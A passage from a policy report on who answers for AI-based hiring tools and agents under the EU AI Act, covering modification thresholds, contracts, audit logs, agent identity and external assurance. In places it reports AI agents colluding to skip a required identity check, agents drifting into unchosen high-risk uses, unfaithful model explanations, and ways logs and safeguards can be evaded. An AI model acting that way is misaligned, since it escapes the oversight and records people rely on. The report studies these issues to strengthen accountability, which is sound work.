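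Schnurr worries that a low threshold would turn many ordinary users into providers. He is right about a single employee who asks a chatbot to rank applicants once. But with a high threshold, a company could get all its rankings from a chatbot and avoid the duties that would protect applicants if it used a purpose-built tool. A workable test might be whether managers knew about the practice and let it continue.

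### A hospital and an agent

The rules above all look for a party that changed something. In two of Schnurr's cases, that search leads nowhere useful.

A hospital uses four high-risk systems from different vendors, each with its own conformity assessment. Before an operation, System A estimates the patient's risk of death or serious complications. System B suggests how much anaesthetic to give and is more cautious with patients whom A rates as high-risk. System C monitors patients on the ward and raises an alarm if they deteriorate. Its threshold is more sensitive for patients whom A rates as high-risk and less sensitive for the others, to avoid constant false alarms. System D helps to allocate beds and plan discharges, partly based on C's output.

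A's vendor now recalibrates its system on a larger and more recent group of patients, which makes it more accurate for the elderly. The vendor declared this kind of update in advance, so it is probably not a substantial modification. But B and C were built around the old scores. A patient whom A used to place in the high-risk class may now fall just below it, and C will then wait longer before it calls a nurse. C performs worse and passes the error on to D, although nobody has changed C and probably no vendor has made a substantial modification.

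Reed and colleagues warned of this kind of failure, and some of the Act's provisions could help. Its rules on monitoring after sale require providers to analyse how their system interacts with other AI systems where relevant, and the written agreements with suppliers could require A's vendor to announce recalibrations. But the vendors of A and C may not know that the hospital feeds A's scores into C. The hospital connected the systems and is the only party certain to know about all four, so it seems the natural one to test the combination after each update. It would need notice of the updates and staff able to run the tests. As a deployer, it has no explicit duty to reassess the whole.

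In the other case, the provider adds planning and the use of external tools to a general-purpose assistant, and a company connects the resulting agent to its internal systems. While working on a wider task, such as cutting overtime costs, the agent might start evaluating employees and assigning shifts, which is a high-risk use. Schnurr observes that the rule on changed purposes fits this case badly, because no person decided to deploy the agent for that use.

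The difficulty is that a system's intended purpose is defined by what the provider writes in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation, so nothing an agent does can change it. Under the draft guidance, a provider that presents its system as broadly applicable and does not exclude high-risk uses is taken to intend them, so it would carry a high-risk provider's duties from the start. Most providers will presumably exclude them. If the agent then starts planning shifts anyway, its provider can point to the exclusion and the company can say that it never chose the use. The company is probably the better candidate for those duties, because it chose which systems to connect, can see what the agent does in them, and could at least have blocked access to the staff records. But the Act doesn't clearly make it the provider.

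Schnurr wants the Commission to leave routine updates alone. His paper appeared in a series that companies including Apple and Microsoft supported or contributed to. He does, however, suggest a periodic check on whether many small updates have together amounted to a substantial modification. That would help with a tool that changes slowly under one vendor. The hospital's systems belong to four vendors, so it would need a check on the whole set.

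### One third of the training compute

Companies also modify general-purpose models themselves, usually by fine-tuning them. The law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that the Act does not settle who is then responsible, and that the European Commission tried to fill the gap with guidelines. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) make the modifier a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of such a change is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The modifier becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

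Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) multiplied by the amount of training data. A common rule of thumb puts it at six operations per parameter for each token, a token being a word or part of a word. Take a model with 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens:

- Original training: 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations.
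- Threshold for a modifier: one third of that, or 2.1 × 10²⁴.
- The hiring vendor's fine-tuning on a million CVs of 1,000 tokens each: 6 × 70 billion × 1 billion = 4.2 × 10²⁰.

The vendor has used one five-thousandth of the threshold. It would need five trillion tokens, or five billion CVs, to reach the threshold.

If the modifier doesn't know how much compute the original model took and can't estimate it, the threshold is a fixed figure instead of a third of the original compute. The figure is a third of 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for others. The model in the example falls below 10²⁵, so if it has no systemic-risk classification, the fallback is about 3.3 × 10²², some sixty times lower than the true threshold. A developer that keeps its figures secret can therefore cause its customers to become providers sooner. The higher fallback is also based on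 a number from 2023. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and EU governments wanted that number updated.

An organisation that modifies a model enough to become its provider usually takes on limited duties, because it has to document only its own changes and the data it added. But if the original model had systemic risk, the law presumes that the modified one does too, and the organisation must notify the Commission and assess and reduce that risk.

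Compute has advantages as a measure. A company can calculate it before it starts modifying a model, and a regulator can check it against computing bills. Because the threshold is relative, it applies equally to modifiers of small and large models. It also spares small firms, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* reports that the Commission currently expects only a few modifiers to become providers.

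The threshold is a poor measure of changed responsibility, though, because it counts how much data a modifier used and ignores what the data contained. Training on the vendor's million CVs would reach only one five-thousandth of the threshold, but it could teach the model to give carers lower scores. A short fine-tuning run on harmful examples can undo much of a model's safety training. Some of the changes that Schnurr lists, such as connecting external tools, rewriting the standing instructions or loosening the filters, need no training.

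This gap matters less for the hiring tool, because its vendor is the provider of a high-risk system regardless of what it does to the model. The gap is larger when someone passes on the model itself rather than a product built on it. A hobbyist or small company could download an open model, cheaply remove its safeguards and publish the result. The modifier falls below the threshold, and the original developer may never learn of the change.

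The Commission's reasoning is convincing for the duties to document training, since a company that added little data has little to document, but it is much less convincing for danger. The guidelines call the one-third figure "indicative", and the underlying test of a significant change could still cover a dangerous modification that used little compute. The FAQ treats the figure more like the test itself. Neither text binds the EU's Court of Justice, which has final authority over what the Act means. It would be better to keep compute as one trigger and add another for anyone who knowingly removes safeguards, however little compute that takes.

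A developer can also avoid becoming the provider by clearly declaring that its model is excluded from the EU market. If another company nevertheless builds the model into a product and sells it there, then under the guidelines that company becomes the model's provider and would have to document training it had no part in.

### Later dates and missing guidelines

The duties on model developers are already in force, and the Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026. The high-risk rules do not yet apply. Hiring tools were due to come under them in August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council postponed this in Regulation 2026/1744, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), citing late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities and assessment arrangements. According to Mayer Brown, the rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk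 systems, including those for hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products.

Systems in service before those dates come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A vendor that puts its hiring tool on the market in November 2027 could therefore keep it outside the rules for years, and would have a reason to avoid any significant redesign, even one that would make the tool fairer.

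*Article 96* (ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu) requires the Commission to issue guidelines on both Article 25 and substantial modification. MLex's *Multiple AI Act guidelines to be developed in 2026, EU Commission says* (2025) reported that the Commission had promised guidance on responsibilities along the value chain during 2026. In May 2026 the Commission published its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), which cover only whether a system is high-risk and leave the duties of providers and deployers to later guidelines. It does not appear to have published the value-chain guidelines by early December 2026. With a year left to prepare, companies therefore have no official answer to most of Schnurr's cases.

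### Where contracts decide

For now, the companies behind a European hiring tool divide much of the responsibility by contract, as companies do in places without a comparable statute, including most of the United States. Such a contract may include a warranty, in which a supplier promises that something is true, for example that it has tested the tool for bias. An indemnity is a promise to cover the other side's losses. A liability cap limits what a party can owe, often to the fees paid over the past year. A use restriction forbids certain purposes and shifts responsibility to whoever ignores it.

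Suppose the hiring vendor pays the model developer $60,000 a year under standard terms that cap the developer's liability at that amount. The retailer, which is the vendor's biggest customer, insists that the vendor indemnify it without a cap. Rejected carers then bring a claim that costs the retailer $2 million, and the model caused most of the problem. The vendor owes the retailer $2 million and can recover at most $60,000 from the developer. If the vendor has forty staff and little insurance, it goes bankrupt, and the retailer bears the rest despite the indemnity.

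That division of liability follows from the unequal bargaining power that Cobbe and colleagues described, not from who caused the harm or who could most easily have prevented it. The vendor depended on the retailer's business, but the developer could do without the vendor's. The firm in the middle can therefore end up with most of the liability and the least money to meet it.

Contracts do have advantages over a statute, because the parties can write one in weeks and can settle matters that the AI Act leaves vague. A retailer could demand ninety days' notice before the vendor changes the underlying model, for instance, or the right to stay on the old version until it has tested the new one. But the vendor can promise this only if the developer makes the same promise to the vendor, and a small customer has too little bargaining power to ask for it.

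In the EU, the Act gives the vendor a legal right to the developer's documentation of a general-purpose model, unless the open-source exemption applies. Once the high-risk rules apply, the vendor will also be entitled to a written agreement on the help it needs to comply. Outside the EU, the vendor gets whatever documentation its contract provides.

However, the Act gives little guidance on what that agreement must contain, and a large developer will probably draft it. The EU's AI Office may publish model terms, but using them would be voluntary. The small vendor would be better protected if those terms applied automatically unless the two sides negotiated others. These contracts can determine which company finally bears the cost of the rejected applicant's claim, but she signed none of them and would need another basis for the claim itself.

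## What records let an investigator follow the chain?

Whatever legal basis the rejected applicant finds for a claim, somebody will have to establish what happened to her application. An investigator would start from the rejection email and work backwards through records that several companies made at different times, mostly for their own purposes. For the hiring tool, the questions and the records that might answer them are roughly these:

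| Question | Record | Likely holder |
|---|---|---|
| Which model scored her? | Model documentation, signed model file, version number in a log | Developer, vendor |
| What else was in the tool? | Component inventory | Vendor |
| What had changed since the last test? | Log of changes and approvals | Vendor, retailer |
| Whose instructions and cut-off applied? | Dated copies of the settings | Vendor, retailer |
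| Which other tools did the software use? | Log of the software's actions, under its own identifier | Whoever runs it |
| Who allowed it to act, and within what limits? | Record of delegated authority | Retailer |
| Did a person approve the rejection? | Decision log | Retailer |

### Documents, inventories and signatures

A developer's model documentation covers a model's training data, testing and intended use. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, point out that such documents are snapshots, often put together by hand for a release. They don't show what was running on a given day months later. They can also be too narrow. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, notes that the draft templates NIST published in July 2026 cover only models and datasets, and leave whole systems to future work. The templates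 therefore have no field for an approval step like the recruiter's.

A component inventory, or "AI bill of materials", lists the models, datasets and software inside a product. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) examined about 97,500 inventories that software had generated for models on Hugging Face, where developers share models. Nearly all the required basic fields were present, but the information an investigator cares about, on intended use, technical limitations and safety risks, was often missing or sparse. Such gaps can occur even when the software works correctly, because it may have no information to enter.

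Signatures help establish only whether a file is the one the developer released. *Sentry* (2025) explains that the signing software computes a hash of the file and signs the hash with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check who signed the file and whether it has changed. NVIDIA signs the models in its catalogue, but according to *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), enforcing the check when a server downloads a model is still manual. An investigator could find a valid signature on the file but no evidence that the server loaded it.

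*What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) describes another problem, caused by compression. Companies often "quantize" a model, rounding its weights so that it needs less memory. Rounding changes the file, so the developer's signature no longer matches. The vendor can sign the compressed version, but that signature doesn't prove which original model was compressed.

### Approvals next to technical changes

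Ojewale and colleagues propose an "audit trail" that puts technical events and human decisions in one chronological record. In one of their scenarios, a customer follows mortgage advice from a bank's chatbot, and the bank's underwriters later tell him the product doesn't suit his income. To investigate, the bank needs to know which version of the chatbot he used, what instructions it had, which customers had access at the time and who approved each of these. In many companies, this information is scattered across tracking tools, configuration files and emails.

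In the proposed design, small programs called emitters send an event to a shared store whenever somebody trains, tests, releases or reconfigures the model. Staff add approvals, waivers (temporary or limited exceptions to a normal control) and attestations, such as a statement that the company had a licence for its training data, by hand. Every entry includes identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment, so an investigator could find all the entries about the retailer's copy of the hiring tool, sort them by date, and see that the vendor switched models on 2 March but nobody approved the switch until 9 March.

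An investigator can follow the chain without the companies pooling their raw logs. The vendor can give the retailer a signed pointer to an entry in the vendor's own audit trail, along with a few harmless details such as the version number and the file's hash. An auditor can later check that the two companies' trails match.

Ojewale and colleagues also wrote a small open-source program that records training runs, requests to a running model and approvals that staff type in. It shows that a company could add such a trail to common AI software without much rewriting. They did not test it with auditors or on a real incident, and they leave open whether a trail changes anyone's behaviour. They warn that a trail gives the order of events but does not show that one caused another.

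### A log with four entries

A record is of little use if the company under investigation can quietly edit it. In a tamper-evident log, each entry carries a digest (a hash) of the entry before it, so a change to an old entry no longer fits what follows. Real logs use a function such as SHA-256. For a version that a reader can check by hand, give each entry a number, add seven times the digest the entry carries, and keep the last two digits. The rejected application might produce this log:

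| Entry | Event | Number | Digest it carries | Its own digest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The tool loads version 12 of the model | 12 | 00 | 12 + 7 × 0 = 12, so 12 |
| 2 | The model gives the applicant a score of 46 | 46 | 12 | 46 + 7 × 12 = 130, so 30 |
| 3 | The recruiter approves the rejection after 4 seconds | 4 | 30 | 4 + 7 × 30 = 214, so 14 |
| 4 | The system emails the applicant at 17:00 | 17 | 14 | 17 + 7 × 14 = 115, so 15 |

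After she complains, somebody at the retailer changes the 4 seconds to 90, which looks better. The digest of entry 3 is now 00, the last two digits of 90 + 210 = 300. Entry 4 still contains the old digest, 14, so anyone who recalculates the chain will find the mismatch.

A cleverer forger could have written 104 seconds, because 104 + 210 = 314, which also ends in 14. With SHA-256, finding a substitute like that is practically impossible. The other ways of getting around the chain also work against real logs.

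One is to change the last entry. Nothing in the log carries the digest of entry 4, so the forger can change the email's time to 09:00 unnoticed. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) tampered with a log of 10,000 events at ten positions. A plain chain revealed nine of the edits but missed the one at the end. They fixed this by sealing each batch of 100 entries with a further digest of the whole batch.

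The forger can also rebuild the chain by changing entry 3 and then replacing the 14 in entry 4 with 00. The log is then consistent, and the only trace is that entry 4's own digest is now 17 instead of 15. That trace helps only if somebody outside the retailer wrote down 15 on the day. A secret key makes rebuilding harder. In *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026), a chain whose digests depend on a key exposed all 500 attempts at tampering, including attempts to forge the digests. A key protects well against a recruiter or an outside hacker, but not against an administrator who has it. As *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes, a log that stays in its operator's hands still requires others to trust the operator.

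Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore publish the batch digests on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single company controls. This also exposes a "fork", where a company keeps two internally consistent versions of its log and shows them to different people. Their system detected every fork when it had the outside copy and none when it didn't. Recording an event took about 48 millionths of a second, and they estimate that publishing costs $2.30 per 100,000 events. Their logs were mostly synthetic and the blockchain fees are projections, but a company would struggle to argue that the method is too expensive. A retailer and a vendor who agree on an outsider in advance don't need a blockchain, since the outsider can keep the digests.

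### A second record

If the hiring tool sent forty rejections without showing them to a recruiter and logged none of them, the chain would still be intact, because it protects only the entries it contains. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that completeness is not one of their goals.

Zhao proves that signatures can't show that a log is complete. Two different histories can leave the same log. In one, a recruiter approved every rejection. In the other, the tool also sent rejections that nobody approved and left them out of the log. An investigator who has only the log can't tell which happened, so they can't soundly conclude that a recruiter approved every rejection.

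The remedy is a second record that neither the tool nor the people running it write. For the retailer, the email server's log would do. If it shows 412 rejections delivered and the tool's log contains only 372 approvals, someone would need to explain why forty rejections have no logged approval. Zhao reports an experiment in which researchers planted 28 omissions and fabrications in an agent's records. A hash-chained log kept by the agent's own software flagged none of them, while a log kept outside that software flagged all 28. The test was small, but the logic suggests the same result elsewhere.

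An auditor can refute the claim that a recruiter approves every rejection with one confirmed exception, but needs evidence about every rejection to support it. Zhao wants companies to settle in advance which policy a claim refers to, what period it covers, which records would decide it, who writes those records and what would count as a failure. If a necessary record is missing, the auditor names it and gives a verdict of "undecidable". This rule is sensible for an auditor, who shouldn't treat a lost file as proof of misconduct, but it would be harsh if applied to the applicant, because the retailer would benefit from losing its own logs.

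Approvals also need a record kept by a system other than the agent. In Zhao's main example, a company claims that a person approves every external email its agent sends. For one email, the agent's chat window recorded a click on "confirm", but the separate server that issues permissions had no permission on record for that email. The agent's own note that somebody agreed is weak evidence. Even a proper permission doesn't show what the person understood, and someone who spends four seconds on a CV may not have understood it.

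### Agents with named owners

If the retailer uses an agent, the investigator also has to separate what the agent did from what its user did. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) warns that systems often log an agent's request as though the user had made it. If the agent looked through the applicant's social media, the recruiter's name could appear beside a search she knew nothing about. The paper proposes a credential with two identifiers, one for the person and one for the agent.

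Several proposals go further and attach a responsible human to every agent. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) proposes that companies keep a registry of each agent's owner, purpose, access rights and next review date, and allow no agent to start work without an entry. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) separates ownership, which ties the agent to a person, from delegation, which lets it do certain things until a set time. The owner can revoke the delegation early. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that an agent should not be able to transfer its credentials. Some payment systems already tie permission to a single act. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes how Google's Agent Payments Protocol binds the user's signed authorisation to the contents of the transaction.

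With records like these, an investigator could start from a signed action, follow the delegations back to a master key, and find the legal entity and the person behind it, as *How to Count AIs* (2026) envisages. This works if every delegation keeps its signature. *AI Identity* (2026) finds that no existing protocol can prove which person authorised which action once agents have passed a task on three or four times. If the retailer's agent hires a background-checking agent, which hires a translation agent, the three companies' logs may not share a format. Logs can also omit details an investigator needs. According to Zhao, the minimum fields in a current draft internet standard for agent identity include the action an agent requested but not specifics such as an email's recipient.

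Agents may also ignore the rules. Kurtz and Krawiecka describe a trial in which two agents agreed to skip part of an identity check that their policy required, apparently because the language model treated the policy as negotiable. Kurtz and Krawiecka conclude that ordinary software outside the model should enforce such checks. Special hardware can prove which code an agent is running but, as they acknowledge, not what the agent will do.

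A named owner gives the investigator someone to question, but naming one could also produce more of the crumple zones Elish described. If the retailer registers the recruiter as the agent's owner, she will answer for software she can't change. The registry should name someone with the power to restrict the agent or switch it off.

### Who keeps the logs under the AI Act

From December 2027, the EU's rules will require a hiring tool to be able to record events automatically throughout its life. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, the logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, and help the provider and deployer monitor the system. The Act lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the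 people who verified the result. The article doesn't expressly require a hiring tool's log to contain the cut-off or the recruiter's name.

Article 19, in the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the provider to keep the logs for at least six months, "to the extent such logs are under their control". The European Commission's *Article 26* page has the same rule for deployers. Other laws, especially on data protection, can change the period. Whichever company runs the tool, the vendor on its own servers or the retailer in-house, will probably hold most of the logs.

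The model developer may have its own logs showing which version of the model processed the vendor's request. These two articles don't appear to cover the developer, because it is neither the provider nor the deployer of the hiring tool, so the vendor would need a contract term to make the developer keep those logs. Six months is also a short retention period. An applicant who learns in September that software rejected her in January may find that the companies have lawfully deleted all their logs, and a court can't order them to disclose evidence that no longer exists.

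*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs and errors miss many of the failures that matter, such as confusion about who was supposed to check what. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, says many deployers would offer an organisation chart as proof of human oversight, when they need a named reviewer, that person's authority to decide, the circumstances that call for intervention and a record of what happened. Technical standards may fill some of these gaps. In September 2026 an international standard on AI logging was at the final-draft stage and a European one was awaiting approval. Article 12 itself doesn't require a hash chain or any other protection against tampering.

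### The people who keep the records

*Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 100 people in 21 countries who build, manage or use algorithmic systems, to find out how record-keeping affects organisations. Of these, 87% said their organisation recorded information about its system automatically, and 47% said it still kept some records by hand. The main reason for keeping records was to monitor or improve performance, cited by 74%, while only 31% cited legal compliance. Records that engineers keep to fix faults may not be the ones an investigator needs.

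Almost a quarter of respondents (23) said that employees had resisted or evaded record-keeping. One described colleagues making mass changes to data to meet their targets, then reversing them after the audit. A hash-chained log of every edit would expose this, because both the change and the reversal would leave entries, but it wouldn't show that an employee had originally entered a wrong figure. Another 16% said their organisation had found faults in its records, such as contradictions or missing details.

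Most respondents who said record-keeping had changed their organisation called the changes positive (50 of 58), and some said colleagues had become more careful. The respondents came from an online survey platform and described their own workplaces, and most had five years' experience or less, so the percentages are weak evidence about companies in general. The accounts of evasion are still a useful warning that people adapt their behaviour to what the system records.

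### Private data, open models and stated reasons

Records can also harm the people and companies they describe. In the same survey, 47% said their organisation used records to monitor or improve staff performance, and one respondent spoke of an "Orwellian feeling". Others feared that a leak would help competitors. A full log of the hiring tool would contain thousands of people's CVs and the vendor's scoring rules. Chappidi and colleagues note that companies that record everything just in case may breach data protection principles.

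Technical measures can resolve some of this conflict. Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt the content of each entry under its own key, so a company could show an auditor three entries out of a thousand without revealing the rest. But anyone who obtains the key for a whole batch can read every entry in it, so the protection depends on cooperation. A handful of entries might be enough to show what happened to the applicant, but showing that the tool disadvantages carers would take records about many other people.

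All these records also depend on someone keeping them, and nobody has to keep them for an altered copy of an open model. Investigators can still examine the copy. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes watermarks, hidden signals that identify a model. Users can disable watermarks that depend on how the software generates text, but ones built into the weights are harder to remove. Researchers have also reconstructed family trees of models by comparing their weights. These methods may show which model a copy came from, but they don't identify who altered it, and they require access to the copy or at least its output.

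Finally, an investigator might hope to read the model's own reasons. Many models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and the hiring tool could store it, including reasons such as "limited recent retail experience". But that text may not reflect what produced the score. Ojewale and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Turpin and others on such unfaithful explanations, *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave the reasoning out of their logs altogether. It varies between models and versions, it raises privacy and intellectual property concerns, and developers' contracts may forbid recording it. Leaving it out seems too strict for an investigation, because a stated reason can be a useful lead even though it doesn't prove what produced the score.

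A better way to find out whether the year of caring counted against the applicant is to run her CV through the tool again, with and without the gap, enough times to allow for random variation. The investigator would need the same model version, instructions and settings that were used on the day, which a good log would identify. The developer would also need to still have that version and be willing, or obliged, to run it.

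## What can an outside assurer vouch for?

Rerunning the applicant's CV might reveal a fault in the hiring tool, but only after the fault had kept her from getting a job. The retailer would prefer to learn of the fault before buying the tool. It probably employs nobody who can test a language model, so it has to rely on someone else's assurance that the tool is sound.

### Who checks, and for whom

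The developer's staff test the model first, and its managers use the results to decide whether to release it. No outsider knows the model as well, but the company also wants to launch on time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes pressure on internal safety teams to narrow their work or sign off early, and warns that people in close-knit teams tend to keep their doubts to themselves.

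The retailer can also check the vendor. It might send a questionnaire, ask for test results and try the tool on last year's applications. Only the retailer relies on this check, which it uses to decide whether to buy, and it sees little beyond what the vendor chooses to show. The retailer's interests also differ from the applicant's, since it may still fill every vacancy with a tool that screens out good candidates who have been carers.

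Many customers, insurers and regulators can use the same independent assessment, which saves each of them from repeating the work. They can rely on it only if the assessor really is independent of the company that pays it. Limited access also weakens assessments. Brundage and colleagues found that, at the end of 2025, most outside evaluators of leading models had only the access that ordinary users have. Developers therefore know their models better than outside evaluators do, but the public has less reason to believe them.

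Assessors also do different kinds of work, and the names are easy to mix up:

| Activity | Question | With the hiring tool | Who relies on the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | How does the system behave? | Score pairs of CVs that differ only in a missing year | The vendor, to fix faults; the retailer, to choose its settings |
| Verification | Is a particular claim true? | Check that the tool runs version 12 of the model, as the vendor states | The retailer, to hold the vendor to its contract |
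| Certification | Does a product or organisation meet a published standard? | Examine the vendor's procedures and issue a certificate | Customers, as a condition of buying |
| Audit | Are the company's claims true, and do its systems and practices meet a standard? | Evaluate the tool and verify the vendor's claims, using its records and staff | Boards, insurers and regulators, to decide how far to trust the company |

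A vendor that has paid for a week of evaluation may well advertise its tool as "independently audited". The difference between an evaluation and an audit matters to the retailer, because an evaluation can measure an effect without judging whether it is acceptable. An evaluator might report that a missing year lowers a candidate's score by three points out of 100, but deciding whether that is too much requires a standard.

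### Conformity assessment under the AI Act

From December 2027, a vendor will have to complete a conformity assessment before selling a hiring tool in the EU. The vendor will do this assessment itself, without an outside inspection. The European Commission's *Article 43* page sets out when a provider must instead involve a notified body, a testing organisation that an EU country has designated for the purpose.

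| High-risk system | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Hiring, education, law enforcement and the other listed uses, apart from biometrics | The provider |
| Biometrics, such as face recognition, where the provider fully applies the EU's harmonised standards or common specifications | The provider or a notified body, as the provider prefers |
| Biometrics in other cases | A notified body |
| AI in products such as medical devices, machinery and lifts | Whoever must assess the product under its own law, often a notified body |

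Harmonised standards are technical standards that the EU accepts as a way of showing compliance. If they are still missing when the rules take effect, and the Commission has issued no common specifications in their place, every provider of a high-risk biometric system will need outside assessment. For biometric systems intended for the police or for immigration and asylum authorities, a public authority carries out the assessment instead of a notified body.

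The European Union's *Annex VI* describes self-assessment, which the Act calls "internal control". The vendor verifies that its quality management system, meaning its procedures for designing, testing and correcting its products, meets the Act's requirements. It examines its technical documentation to judge whether the tool complies. It also checks that its development process and its arrangements for monitoring the tool after sale match the documentation. The declaration the retailer receives is therefore based on the vendor's assessment of its own work.

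A notified body assesses the quality management system and the documentation, then keeps the management system under surveillance and can run further tests. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026) point out in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* that internal control has no equivalent of this surveillance. They consider it essential for AI because a single inspection can't settle much about a system that keeps learning or whose workings nobody can fully explain, so an assessor also needs to see how the company deals with changes over time. All four authors work for Germany's accreditation body, which checks the competence of testing organisations and would gain from more outside assessment, but their argument is sound.

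The Commission can extend the notified-body procedure to hiring tools without a new statute. It must first consider how well internal control prevents harm and whether there are enough notified bodies to do the work. Evidence on how well internal control works will be hard to collect, because a vendor that does a poor job of assessing itself is unlikely to report it.

The original Act also left a gap for AI in regulated products. Under some product laws, a notified body could assess the product without examining the maker's quality management system. Jacobs and colleagues warned that the Commission's proposed correction would, in some cases, let the notified body examine the management system without testing the AI. The final text, which the European Parliament and Council adopted in July 2026, requires the assessment to cover both.

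Jacobs and colleagues identify another gap that still hasn't been closed. The Act treats AI in a product as high-risk only if the product's own law requires outside assessment, and most custom-made medical devices are exempt from that requirement. Custom-made diagnostic software could therefore escape the high-risk rules even if an error in it might kill a patient. Passing an assessment also doesn't protect a provider from product liability. According to Jacobs and colleagues, it often doesn't even show that a system meets every safety requirement.

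### A certificate for the company's procedures

A vendor that wants outside assurance for its tool can seek certification under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI management systems. A management system is a set of policies, roles and procedures that determine, for example, who approves a release and what staff do after a complaint. IEC (2025), which publishes the standard jointly with ISO, classes this certification as a third-party activity, so a company can't certify itself.

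ISO (2025) published a standard for certifiers, ISO/IEC 42006, in July 2025. It adds AI-specific requirements to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems. It covers auditors' knowledge of AI, conflicts of interest, liability, audit length, surveillance after certification and the withdrawal of certificates. An accreditation body can check the certifier against these rules, and the certifier checks the vendor against ISO/IEC 42001. Neither check requires anyone to test the vendor's tool on a CV.

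Suppose the vendor's procedures require a fairness test before each release. The certifier picks three releases, finds a signed test report for each, interviews the manager who signed them and rightly issues a certificate. But the vendor's test compares only men with women and older candidates with younger ones, so the tool keeps marking down people with a missing year. The certifier has established that the vendor looks for problems in an orderly way, but not whether this tool has one.

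Jacobs and colleagues note that accreditation under ISO/IEC 17021-1 alone does not give a certifier the competence to assess technical systems. European accreditation bodies therefore prefer ISO/IEC 17065, a product-certification standard, for notified bodies that assess biometric systems under the AI Act. ISO/IEC 42006 should produce certifiers who know more about AI, and ISO says product-certification schemes can incorporate it. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is still a statement about the company's management.

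Such a certificate has some value to the retailer, because the vendor's procedures influence what happens on the days a test doesn't cover. But the certificate may cover only part of the vendor's business, so the retailer should check its scope.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues focus on the larger companies that train the most capable models. They propose that every audit of such a company carry an AI Assurance Level from 1 to 4, so that readers know how much the auditor checked and how much it took on trust.

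| Level | Time and access | What the auditor takes on trust | Example of a conclusion | Feasibility, as of January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | Most of what the company says | In three weeks, the auditor found no evidence that the model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack | Feasible, with early pilots complete |
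| 2: moderate | Months; partial access to the model's internals; test logs, incident records and staff interviews | That the samples are typical and the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor | The auditor reproduced the company's tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure | Expected by mid-2026, with investment |
| 3: high | Years; full access to all models, and a view of major decisions as managers make them | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | The company has made no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Possibly early 2027, with investment |
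| 4: very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, tests of the hardware and unannounced inspections | Very little, mainly that nobody has invented an unknown way to cheat | The company is keeping to agreed limits, even if it has tried to evade them | Possibly late 2027, with investment |

The dates are forecasts, and the two highest levels depend on technology that did not exist when the paper appeared. Brundage and colleagues recommend Level 1 as the minimum for companies near the frontier and Level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. They count the research organisation METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk among the first Level 1 audits. Their cost estimates, which they call very uncertain, range from $300,000–$600,000 for Level 1 to several million dollars a year for Levels 3 and 4.

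Readers can easily take a Level 1 conclusion to show more than it does. An auditor who finds no evidence of a dangerous ability in three weeks hasn't shown that the ability is absent, and a more skilful tester might find it. Financial auditors face the same problem because the public takes a clean audit as a guarantee against fraud.

The main difficulty between Levels 2 and 3 is completeness, as it was with Zhao's logs. At Level 2, a company could keep a model without safeguards in a department that the auditor never samples. At the higher levels, auditors therefore look for an independent second record, such as an account of computing power. If a company's chips ran for a million hours and its declared projects account for only 800,000, somebody has to explain the rest. Even this second record would not reveal that an employee had carried out a model's weights on a USB stick.

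If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to draw an adverse inference, or count the refusal against the company. This is stricter than Zhao's verdict of "undecidable" and better for people who depend on the audit.

### Why audit the company as well as the model?

An auditor can be right about a model and still mislead people about the company that made it. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for judging the whole by only one part, and they describe several ways to make this mistake.

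A developer may offer its best-behaved public model for testing while its own staff use an internal version with wider permissions. It may change the filters or connect new tools after the test, so the tested model behaves differently in the product. Parts that are safe separately can also be unsafe together. A model may refuse a harmful request in a chat but carry it out in small steps when it works as an agent. A company may protect its public service well but its stored weights poorly, and a thief who copies the weights can run the model without the company's filters.

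To avoid these errors, auditors would examine the company's models and systems, its computing hardware and its governance, including who can stop a release and whether staff feel able to object. Examining governance also helps auditors decide how far to trust everything else, since a safety report is less credible if its writer would have lost a bonus for delaying the launch.

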